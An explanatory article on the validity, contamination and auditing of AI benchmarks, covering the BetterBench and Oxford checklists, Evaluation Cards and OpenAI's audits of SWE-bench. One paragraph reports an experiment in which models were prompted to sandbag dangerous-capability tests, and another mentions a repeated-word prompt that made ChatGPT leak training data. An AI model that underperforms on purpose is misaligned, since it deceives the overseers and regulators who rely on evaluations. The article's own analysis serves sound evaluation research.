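# Governing and auditing AI benchmarks: validity, transparency, contamination and real-world relevance

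## What a benchmark is and when its scores can be trusted

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface, used as a reference point for measuring heights. Benchmarks have steered AI research for decades, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, AI methods failed to beat plain statistical ones on a US military speech-recognition test, which contributed to a loss of funding. In 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet image-classification contest by a wide margin and set off the deep-learning boom.

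Benchmark scores now also influence which models companies buy and release, and the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several provisions, so it matters what goes into a score.

### From one question to a score

Suppose a benchmark tests whether models can read timetables. One item, meaning one question with its answer, might be: "A train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive?" The benchmark maker stores a reference answer, 16:15. A program sends the question to the model, compares the reply with the reference answer, and gives one point for a match and zero otherwise. If the benchmark has 200 items and the model gets 164 right, its score is 82%. The metric is the rule that turns the replies into that score.

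The benchmark's maker has already made several debatable choices. A strict metric gives zero for "4:15 pm", while a looser one accepts it. Taking a plain average is also a choice. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that it treats every item as equally valuable. An easy question about a train then counts as much as a hard one about three connections and a time zone.

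Chance also affects the score, because the 200 items are only a sample of the questions the maker could have written. For a score $s$ on $n$ items, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is roughly $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, here about 2.7 percentage points. If a rival model scores 78%, the standard error of the gap is about 4 points, so the gap would have to be nearly 8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. Comparing the two models item by item can give a more precise estimate of the gap, but it requires their results on each item as well as the averages.

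### Where scores mislead

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a measurement from the claims people base on it. For example, a system's score of 15 out of 20 on Mathematical Olympiad problems is a measurement. Claiming from that score that the system reasons like a human expert requires far more evidence than claiming that it can probably do textbook algebra. A benchmark is therefore valid only for particular claims, and anyone who calls it valid should specify which ones.

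**Construct validity** is the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability the benchmark claims to measure. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested it for six image benchmarks by removing the images. Four leading models kept, on average, 70–80% of their normal accuracy. That figure somewhat overstates the defect because it includes points that blind guessing would earn. The team also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing any X-rays, it outscored human radiologists and every leading model in the comparison on the held-out questions, which guessing can't explain. A high score on that benchmark could therefore reflect skill at reading X-rays or at spotting patterns in how people word questions about them.

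**External validity** is the degree to which test results hold in real use. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to three chatbots and to 1,298 people in the UK, some of whom could use a chatbot. Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. Users left out symptoms and often failed to take up correct suggestions. The models date from 2024, so the exact figures are old, but the gap arose in the interaction between people and chatbots, which medical exams don't test.

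**Reliability** means that the same model gets the same result when someone repeats the test or changes it trivially. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of questions that most people find easy, groups 544 questions into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. If errors at a 97% success rate were random, a model would get through all sixteen attempts only about 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster in particular questions. Because the team picked questions that some model had already failed, these figures are not everyday error rates, but they show how much a single-try score can overstate reliability for someone who needs the same task done correctly every day.

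**Contamination** is exposure of a model to test items or their answers before or during the test. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists four forms of exposure that inflate scores to different degrees: the exact item, a paraphrase, the document behind the item, and later discussion of the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. After answering one question from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next problems in the test with their solutions, including a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval. Across 20 benchmarks, it had the highest average of the four models, 85.2, but when every leaked item was marked wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest. This correction is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved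 some leaked items without relying on the leak, so 68.6 is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate of its ability.

Uneven leakage was enough to reverse the models' order in the ERNIE case, which weakens the common defence that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong. The best evidence for that defence, cited in Koyejo's *Compass and certificate*, is that when researchers built a fresh ImageNet test set in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points but the models kept almost the same order. Koyejo calls such a benchmark a good compass and a bad thermometer. However, the new test set was a harder sample of the same task, so the result doesn't show that rankings also hold when leakage is uneven.

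A benchmark is **saturated** when the leading models score so alike that it no longer separates them. A buyer who picks a model with 98.9% over one with 98.6% may be relying on a difference that is only noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. It divided the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the gap's standard error to get $R$, then computed an index, $e^{-R^2}$, which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks to zero. It classed a benchmark as highly saturated if the index was at least 0.7, which means a gap smaller than about 0.6 standard errors, and 29 of the 60 met that threshold.

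The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the study treats test size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the study used the square root of the number of items, so a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. With the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order from most to least saturated barely changed. Saturation can also be a good sign, since models that saturate a valid test may have mastered the task.

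### Who gains from which score

The person who reads a score is rarely the person who produced it. A benchmark maker designs and maintains the test, and a funder pays for it. A model developer trains the model. A leaderboard operator publishes the ranking. At the far end, a buyer or a regulator has to decide something. Each has reasons to welcome particular results:

| Party | A high score brings | A low score brings | A secret score brings |
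|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark maker | Attention, when a famous model sets a record | A test that looks hard and stays in use | Items that last longer |
| Funder | A return, if it also builds or backs models | A case for more research money | Knowledge that rivals lack |
| Model developer | Sales, investors, prestige | Lighter rules, if the test measures dangerous abilities | No embarrassment over weak results |
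| Leaderboard operator | News, when the top place changes hands | Room for the next record | Goodwill from developers who want private trials |
| Buyer | A justification for the purchase | A bargaining point | A test that sellers cannot train for |
| Regulator | Grounds to step in, if the test measures danger | Grounds to leave a model alone | A test that is harder to game, and harder to defend in public |

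The developer's interests are the best documented. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that developers can publish only the benchmarks on which their models do well, and that outside testers have sometimes found lower scores than the developers reported. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in their 2025 release announcements. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, which makes it hard for buyers to compare products. The study left out the longer technical documents, where there may be more overlap. Of the people who wrote the benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry, so benchmark makers and model developers are often colleagues.

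A developer can also gain from a low score, for instance by escaping safety rules. Making a model underperform on purpose is called sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their scores on harmless ones. The experiment shows that sandbagging is possible, but it is not evidence that any company has done it.

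Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that private benchmark makers spend too little on validity because they pay the full cost of a better test but capture only part of its value to society. They deduce this from an economic model and offer no accounts from actual makers, but the argument fits a field in which anyone can use a public test for free.

Koyejo points out that a company that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot before it buys a product. A regulator often doesn't have that option. It needs reliable evidence before the product reaches the public, and that evidence comes from companies with a strong incentive to optimise for whatever threshold the regulator sets.

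### What an auditor can check

A benchmark audit is a documented check, against stated criteria, of the test items, a reported score, or the organization that runs the test.

An audit of the items checks whether the questions are clear, the reference answers correct and the grading fair. Even a well-resourced team can find many faults in its own work. Before publication, Kelly and colleagues audited 251 question families, each built around a question that at least three out of four people had solved, and threw out 115 of them, nearly half, for ambiguity, wrong answers or similar faults.

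Auditing a score means reconstructing how it was produced: which version of the model was tested, which prompts were used, how many attempts were allowed, and whether the model had already seen the items. The recalculation in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* is an audit of this kind. It found nothing wrong with the HumanEval problems themselves, but it showed that ERNIE's ability could not be inferred from its score.

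An auditor would assess the operator separately from the test itself, asking who pays the body that runs the test, who can see the answers, whether some developers get more attempts than others, and what happens when somebody reports a mistake. Both checks matter because an honest operator can still run a broken test, and even flawless items are little help if a developer has had the answers for months.

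How much of this an outsider can do depends on what the maker publishes. Item transparency means publishing the questions and answers. Procedural transparency means publishing how people made, funded, ran, scored and checked the benchmark, but not its live items. Esposito and Zhang argue that the two have opposite effects on validity.

Publishing a benchmark's items lets outsiders find mistakes in them. Asadi and colleagues could strip the images from six benchmarks because they had the questions. But developers train models on text from the web, where published answers also end up. Outsiders usually can't search the training data for these answers, as *Excess Separability* explains, so they have to use indirect tests. One method is to hide a wrong option from a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. A model that produces the exact wording has probably seen the item. Using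 this test on three leading models, *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found clearly more signs of memorisation on existing public benchmarks than on newly written questions.

Many benchmark makers therefore compromise by publishing some items and withholding others. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, publishes its method, its results and some sample items, and withholds only the live ones. Testing a company's model still means sending the questions to that company, and not every company offers terms that rule out storing them or training on them. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 as a held-out set. Google has that set and also builds some of the models on the leaderboard. Anyone relying on the ranking would want to know who inside Google can open the file, and Google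 could tell them without revealing any items.

### The Joint Research Centre's review

The broadest catalogue of benchmark problems comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, where Eriksson and colleagues work. They reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024. They began with one well-known critical paper from 2021, followed its references and the later work that cited it, and repeated this for each relevant find. They kept publications whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks and by default left out those that introduced or applied new ones. They then sorted the criticisms into nine overlapping groups:

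1. **Data and documentation.** It is often hard to trace who made a dataset, when and how. One model seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them.
2. **Construct validity.** Four benchmarks for fairness in language models never pinned down contested terms such as "stereotype".
3. **Social context.** Makers overlook what users need. For the tasks that clinicians most urgently wanted help with, one study found no benchmarks at all.
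4. **Narrow scope.** Most benchmarks test text, safety tests are mostly in English, and a single run often has to stand for everything a model can do.
5. **Commercial roots.** Companies use scores as marketing, which discourages self-criticism.
6. **Gaming.** This group includes contamination and sandbagging. In a 2024 study of 30 models, developers had reported overlap between training and test data for only nine.
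7. **Community vetting.** Benchmarks become standards because researchers keep citing them, whether or not they suit the purpose.
8. **Speed.** Models outgrow tests, and some evaluations take months to carry out.
9. **Unknown unknowns.** Nobody can write an item for a danger that nobody has foreseen. Asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever once made it spill its training data.

A search that follows citations outward from a critique will mostly find more critiques, so the review is weak evidence of how common each of these problems is, though it is good evidence that each occurs. It also doesn't rank them.

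The review says a benchmark should be well documented and have clearly defined tasks and metrics before people rely on it. Its design should take account of different cultures and perspectives, and it should test real-world abilities in other media as well as text. Its makers should update it to prevent gaming and contamination, revalidate results as models improve, and report errors and unintended consequences as well as successes. The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025), a news item about the review, adds that policymakers should help assess which benchmarks meet these conditions. The review carries a notice that its views are not the Commission's official position.

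Its most far-reaching recommendation is that benchmarks face "the same demands concerning transparency, fairness, and explainability" as AI models. *A comprehensive and trustworthy benchmark of AI methods for change detection* (2026), a paper on satellite images, gives the good reason that a model is less transparent if nobody can audit the comparison used to choose it.

But the review doesn't define transparency, fairness or explainability for a benchmark. Transparency could mean publishing the test items, which would invite the contamination the review also aims to prevent, or publishing only the procedure. Fairness could mean treating the people whose languages and cultures appear in the questions fairly, or letting developers compete on equal terms, and a benchmark could do one without the other. Explainability is even vaguer. It could require a reason for each reference answer, an account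 of why a model failed, or just a clear derivation of the final score. The review also doesn't set a pass mark, say who should do the checking, or specify what happens if a benchmark fails. It calls for standard methods of judging whether a benchmark deserves trust, but leaves them for later work.

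## Checklists for benchmark makers: BetterBench and the Oxford review

The Joint Research Centre's review did not specify exactly what a benchmark maker must do or how an outsider could check it. Two academic groups have written lists that do. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets out 46 criteria and scores 24 benchmarks against them. *Measuring what Matters*, the Oxford review (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), examines 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and makes eight recommendations based on the faults it found. BetterBench mostly covers whether other people can understand, run and repeat a test, while the Oxford list covers whether the test measures the right thing.

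### BetterBench

Reuel and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, read advice on benchmarking from AI and from other fields, including transistor hardware, environmental quality and bioinformatics. They also interviewed more than 20 policymakers, model developers, benchmark makers, model users and researchers. BetterBench scores a practice only if makers control it, the authors and interviewees agreed on it, and an outsider can readily check it. These conditions exclude some of the most important questions. BetterBench puts resistance to gaming on a separate list of things makers should consider but get no points for. It lists construct validity among the "open challenges" because judging it takes specialists in each subject.

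BetterBench divides a benchmark's life into five stages and sets criteria for the first four. During design (14 criteria), the maker decides what to test and how. During implementation (10 criteria), the maker collects the items and writes the scoring code, and during documentation (19 criteria), the maker explains both to users. During maintenance (3 criteria), the maker fixes faults and answers questions. At retirement, the maker archives the material and tells people to stop using the test. Retirement has no criteria because nobody can score how a maker will retire a benchmark that is still in use.

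The number of criteria differs between versions. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a policy brief by the same team, lists 11 implementation criteria, which brings the total to 47. The extra one is probably reporting uncertainty, which the paper puts under implementation in one place and documentation in another. The conference abstract by Reuel and colleagues mentions only 40 criteria, and the fill-in checklist for makers also has 40 entries. The six missing from the checklist include how people labelled the data and how representative the data are, so a maker who works from the checklist alone would skip two questions that matter for validity.

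BetterBench gives a benchmark 15 points for each criterion it meets, 10 for each it partly meets, 5 if the maker mentions the issue without dealing with it, and 0 otherwise. At least two authors scored each benchmark separately and then agreed on a result. They averaged the points for each stage, excluding criteria that didn't apply, and considered an average of 10 or more reasonably good.

The 5-point step is generous, since a maker who wrote that statistical uncertainty matters but didn't report any would get 5 points on that criterion. A benchmark whose maker acknowledged every problem and fixed none would average 5. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, averaged 5.5, the lowest of the 24 benchmarks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, averaged 11.0. Anthropic's 2024 announcement of its Claude 3 models reported results on both without mentioning any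 difference in quality.

Implementation was the weakest stage, averaging 6.2, against 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results, and another four had one that covered only some of them. For 14 benchmarks, the makers neither tested the same model more than once nor reported any uncertainty. Only three had an automatic check that the latest version of the code still worked. These gaps affect the scores. If users have to write their own scoring programs, some will grade more strictly than others, and their results will not be comparable.

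The BetterBench team promised to keep adding assessments to a public website. The site now has a searchable database with design and usability scores, a rating of one to three stars and an explanation for each criterion. Makers can submit a benchmark or ask for a re-assessment. In September 2026 the home page still described the original 24 benchmarks and gave no count of later additions. It also advertised statistically significant quality differences between benchmarks for foundation models (large general-purpose models) and benchmarks for other AI systems. In the paper, however, the team tested for that difference in the average design and usability scores and didn't find it.

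### The Oxford review of 445 benchmarks

For the review, Andrew Bean and a large team led by the Oxford Internet Institute started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed off-topic papers, leaving 522, and 29 experts accepted 445 of them. On a trial sample of 50 papers, the model's choices had an F1 score of 84% against human labels (F1 combines false alarms and misses), so it may have discarded some papers that belonged in the review.

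One expert read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, where the items came from, how the scoring worked and what evidence the makers gave for their claims. To check consistency, the team had 46 randomly chosen papers reviewed twice. Agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, so the percentages are rough, especially where the experts had to use judgment.

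Whether a definition is contested is also a judgment. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, and the experts considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has many possible meanings. The 47.8% applies only to benchmarks with a definition, though people sometimes quote it as a share of all benchmarks. Of the full set, about 37% had a contested definition, 22% had none, and about four in ten had a widely agreed one.

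Reuse was also common. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 42.6% took at least some items from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% took some from human exams or other existing sources. Elsewhere, the paper gives 38.2% as the share for earlier benchmarks and exams combined, as does a summary by Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), but the combined share can't be smaller than the 42.6% for earlier benchmarks. Reused questions carry over the design choices of their source. For example, AIME, a US mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A model could do well on them and still fail with larger numbers.

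In the Oxford review, only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The equivalent figure in BetterBench was higher, at 10 of 24, but those were mostly well-known benchmarks, and repeated runs alone could meet the criterion. Of the Oxford papers, 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The Oxford sample leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, which may be better or worse.

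Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. **Define the phenomenon.** State precisely what the test covers and what it leaves out, and measure separate parts separately.
2. **Measure only that phenomenon.** Check whether unrelated demands, such as a strict answer format, affect the score. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, models had to reply in a structured format that can itself be difficult.
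3. **Build a representative dataset.** Sample from the whole range of possible tasks, check every item, and include variations that are known to trip models up.
4. **Acknowledge the limits of reused data.** Explain what has changed and compare scores on the old and new versions.
5. **Prepare for contamination.** Test for it, and keep a held-out set.
6. **Compare models statistically.** Justify the number of items and report uncertainty for every main score.
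7. **Analyse the errors.** Find out whether models fail because they lack the ability in question or for some other reason.
8. **Justify construct validity.** Explain each step from the definition to the tasks, the metric and the final claim.

Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its makers wrote new problems, had people check them, and reported variation over several runs. But the problems require arithmetic as well as reasoning, and the makers gave their own model a calculator, which other testers may not do. Bean and colleagues would rather let models answer with a mathematical expression for the scoring program to evaluate. They note that GSM8K has no held-out set, and that models did markedly worse when other researchers wrote similar new problems. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but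 that claims about logical reasoning in general need more explanation.

### A compliance file for one benchmark

Suppose a passengers' association builds RailDesk, a benchmark of 500 questions that travellers might ask at a station information desk. One might be how to reach a certain town by nine in the morning with a wheelchair. A rail company wants to use the scores to choose a chatbot. To follow both lists, the association would need a file roughly like this:

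| | Duty | What RailDesk's file contains | Source | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Write** | Definition | "Finding a journey that meets the traveller's stated needs", excluding fares and live delays | Both | Low |
| | Proper use | Typical users, such as commuters and tourists; a warning that a high score doesn't make a chatbot safe to leave unsupervised | BetterBench | Low |
| | Origin of items | Real enquiries, sampled by number of changes, time of day and access needs, with details of consent and labelling | Both | High |
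| | Limits | Weak points of the design, and differences from similar benchmarks | Both | Low |
| **Test** | Answers | Two station clerks answer every question separately, and a third settles disagreements | Oxford | High |
| | Unrelated abilities | Results with the timetable removed, and a separate test of clock arithmetic | Oxford | Medium |
| | Wording | Four phrasings of each question | Both | Medium |
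| | Reference points | Scores for random guessing and for human clerks | BetterBench | High |
| | Uncertainty | Repeated runs and an error margin for each score | Both | Medium |
| | Errors | A sample of wrong answers, sorted by cause | Oxford | Medium |
| **Publish** | Code | Scoring program, instructions and a script that reproduces the first results | BetterBench | Medium |
| | Items | 400 public questions and 100 held-out ones | Both | Low |
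| | Rules | Licence, content warnings and a ban on training on the questions | BetterBench | Low |
| **Maintain** | Support | A named contact, replies to problem reports within three months and a yearly code check | BetterBench | Recurring |
| | Versions | A new version number when questions change, and a notice when the test retires | BetterBench (advice, no points) | Recurring |

The public files should also include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. The association can't force developers to do this, as Reuel and colleagues admit.

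Neither list includes an estimate of the work these duties take, but the hours of skilled work are easy to calculate. If a clerk needs five minutes per question, two clerks need about 83 hours in total to answer all 500, plus time to settle disagreements. The human reference score takes another 42 hours per person and requires different clerks, because those who wrote the answer key would get inflated scores. Four phrasings and five runs produce 10,000 answers for each chatbot, which is practical for short replies but wouldn't be if every item were a programming task that took hours.

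Reuel and colleagues point out that many of their criteria are easy to meet, even for existing benchmarks. Adding a licence and a contact address, for example, takes an afternoon. They also concede that the requirement to involve subject experts may favour institutions with money and connections. Maintenance takes little work in any one month but has no set end, and it may well need to continue after the grant that paid for the test runs out.

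Two entries in the file conflict. To earn full marks on reproducibility, RailDesk would have to release the inputs behind all its published results, which would expose the held-out questions. BetterBench's separate criterion on data access is more flexible, because a maker can earn full marks by giving evaluators private access. RailDesk could report one score on the 400 public questions, which anyone could reproduce, and another on the 100 held-out questions, which outsiders would have to take on trust or check under a confidentiality agreement.

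### Why a score needs an error margin

Say chatbot A answers 400 of RailDesk's 500 questions correctly, or 80%, and chatbot B answers 410, or 82%. If the questions are independent, the standard error of A's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. That gives a 95% interval from about 76.5% to 83.5%, which easily includes B's score. The standard error of the gap between them is about 2.5 points, more than the gap itself. If the two chatbots were equally good, one would still beat the other by two points or more about 42% of the time. The rail company has very little reason to pay extra for B.

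By the same calculation, a benchmark would need about 3,000 questions for a two-point gap to pass the usual 95% threshold, and about 12,000 for a one-point gap. Reuel and colleagues repeat the advice that a benchmark should reliably detect a 1% improvement, although they don't score benchmarks on it. Few makers who check every item by hand could follow that advice.

The company can do better by comparing the chatbots question by question, since both answered the same ones. Suppose B alone was right on 20 questions, A alone was right on 10, and they were both right or both wrong on the rest. The standard error of the gap then falls to about 1.1 points, and B's lead is almost convincing. If B alone was right on 65 and A alone on 55, the standard error is about 2.2 points and the lead could easily be luck. The overall scores are 80% and 82% in both cases, so the company needs the results for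 each question to tell which case it has.

All of this assumes that the questions are independent. If RailDesk had five questions about each of 100 timetables, a chatbot that misread one timetable might get all five wrong. In the worst case there would be only 100 independent observations, and the standard error would be 4 points. Running the test again wouldn't fix that, because repeated runs show how much a chatbot's answers vary between attempts but don't add questions.

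The held-out set has the same weakness. If a chatbot scores 80% on the 400 public questions and 74% on the 100 held-out ones, the gap could be due to contamination or chance. With so few held-out questions, chance alone could produce a gap of up to nearly 9 points, so RailDesk's held-out set would detect only severe contamination.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, accounts for uncertainty in its leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of academic questions. It ranks one model above another only if their 95% intervals don't overlap, so A and B would share a rank. This rule is stricter than it needs to be. With 500 questions, it would require a lead of nearly 7 points, while testing the difference directly would require about 5. For a buyer, though, missing a small real difference is usually less harmful than relying on a ranking based on noise.

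### Evaluation Cards

Even if RailDesk's maker published every error margin, a chatbot company could still quote only "82%". *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this part of the problem with a common reporting format, released in June 2026, that combines information about the benchmark, the model and the test run in one record. The team based the format on 52 papers about evaluation practice and refined it through interviews with people who produce or use test results. Software fills in most of the record from public sources, because developers have rarely kept up with forms they must complete by hand.

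Each card traces a score to its origin. For a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, for instance, the card lists the version of the test (MATH-500), the section (advanced mathematics), the metric (accuracy) and the collection of results in which the score appeared. It also shows whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other testers got a different one. Researchers can see the technical settings, while policymakers get a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

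Reuel, Chim and colleagues applied the format to 635 benchmarks, 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The missing settings were usually the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. In 180 cases, the database had results for the same model and benchmark from both the developer and an outside tester. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

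The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, or three out of 28, but this figure probably makes the documentation look worse than it is. The software had found detailed descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with such a description were 93% complete, and the others 11%. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, had 26 of the 28 fields. So the median mostly reflects how many descriptions the software has collected so far. A maker may have written a good paper that isn't in the database yet. Some of the missing test settings could have the same explanation, since the database doesn't contain everything that developers publish.

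The lack of outside checks is more worrying. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The threshold ignores chance, and on a 30-question test, two answers that change between runs are enough to cross it. The 14-point spread on MATH-500, which has 500 questions, is much harder to explain by chance, and differences in test setup are a likelier cause.

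### Do checklists reward paperwork?

A maker could fill in every line of RailDesk's file and still have a poor benchmark, and BetterBench makes this too easy. Within the documentation stage, a quick-start guide counts as much as an account of the benchmark's limitations. No criterion requires the reference answers to be right, so a maker can earn full marks by describing how people produced and checked them. Establishing that the answers are right takes an item-by-item audit.

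When Reuel and colleagues filled in the BetterBench checklist for BetterBench itself, they answered "yes" to two items without showing that they had met them. For an automatic check on their code, they explained that they would include one when they released it. For documenting their normative assumptions, they left the justification blank. These lapses are small, but Reuel and colleagues wrote the criteria and had good reason to take them seriously, so a company in a hurry would probably do worse.

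Reuel and colleagues accept that makers could game the scores by meeting only the easy criteria. They reply that meeting those is still better than meeting none, and that they offer a minimum standard, which can't show whether a benchmark suits a particular use. The first reply is true, but a buyer may have to choose between a well-documented test and a more valid one with worse documentation, and BetterBench could score the less valid one higher. The paper doesn't compare its scores with any independent measure of validity, such as the share of faulty items, so readers can't tell how often that happens.

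Bean and colleagues have a better answer, because much of their checklist directly concerns validity. They want makers to use it early, while the design can still change, and to publish it with an explanation for every item they skip. They don't expect any benchmark to satisfy every item. A maker can still write a fluent justification for a bad test, but some of the items involve experiments, which are harder to fake. For example, a trial run without the images would have revealed the fault in the chest X-ray benchmark on which a text-only model beat radiologists, while even a thorough description of the dataset would have missed it. The recommendation to measure only the intended ability gives makers good reason to try such a run.

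Reuel, Chim and colleagues worry about the same misuse, which they call "safetywashing", because a developer could present a complete card as proof of a rigorous test. They therefore put no grades or pass marks on their cards and state that completeness measures only documentation. They admit that they can't fully prevent the misreading.

The risk grows if a checklist becomes a legal requirement. Reuel and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept only benchmarks that complete the BetterBench checklist or reach a certain score, whereas the Stanford HAI brief only urges policymakers to encourage good practice. A company that needs a pass to sell its product has much more to gain by cheating than an academic who fills in the checklist voluntarily, and under the present rules it could collect points just for mentioning problems. A regulator using the checklist should drop those points,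 give the most weight to tests whose results could embarrass the maker, and have someone other than the maker do the scoring.

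## Two coding tests audited by OpenAI: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro item by item, which BetterBench doesn't do. Companies routinely quote scores on both benchmarks when they release models that write code. After the first audit, OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Less than five months later, it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI had produced SWE-bench Verified, and its models compete on both benchmarks.

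### How a past bug fix becomes an item

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer who resolves an issue submits a patch (a set of changes to the code), usually with tests, short programs that run the code and check what it does. To make an item, the benchmark maker restores the project's code to its state before the patch. The model gets this old code and the text of the issue, but not the tests or the original patch, which serves as the reference answer.

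The model's patch then has to pass two groups of hidden tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The second group passes both before and after the original fix, so it catches patches that break something else. If the patch fails any test, the model scores zero on that item.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had 2,294 items from 12 Python projects, and many were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. According to *UTBoost* (2025), OpenAI enlisted 93 professional developers to review items. Each of 1,699 items had three independent reviewers, and in August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 items that had passed the review. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

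### The February 2026 audit

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the test items were responsible. OpenAI selected 138 items that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

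They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required some detail of the original patch that a correct solution didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

One of the 49 comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. According to the issue, pyreverse ignores type hints, which programmers write to show what kind of value a variable holds. If a hint marks `a` as a string, the diagram should show `a : String`, but it doesn't.

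The programmer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function named `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't include that name, and nothing about the problem requires it, but the hidden tests import `get_annotation` from Pylint's code. If a model writes a good fix but calls its function `read_type_hint`, the import fails and the tests stop with an error before checking a single diagram. The model gets zero unless it guesses or remembers the name.

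The other common fault is tests that check for fixes the description doesn't mention, as in an item from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original patch resolved three issues and the tests cover all three, but the model is given only one of them. As a result, models often fixed the bug described and still failed the item.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 items OpenAI audited, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. OpenAI chose those items because a model kept failing them, and unfair tests make models fail, so the sample was bound to contain a disproportionate number of flawed items. The 82 flawed items are 16.4% of all 500. If the engineers judged them correctly, that is a minimum, since the audit didn't cover the other 362. It is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10% for the whole set, given in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

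The tests for the 362 unaudited items probably don't reject most correct fixes, because o3 passed them reliably, but they could easily accept wrong ones. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stricter tests and applied them to 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The patches came from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard (an agent is a model with software that lets it read files and run commands). The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. Stricter tests can also be unfair, but an audit that examines only failures cannot find undeserved passes.

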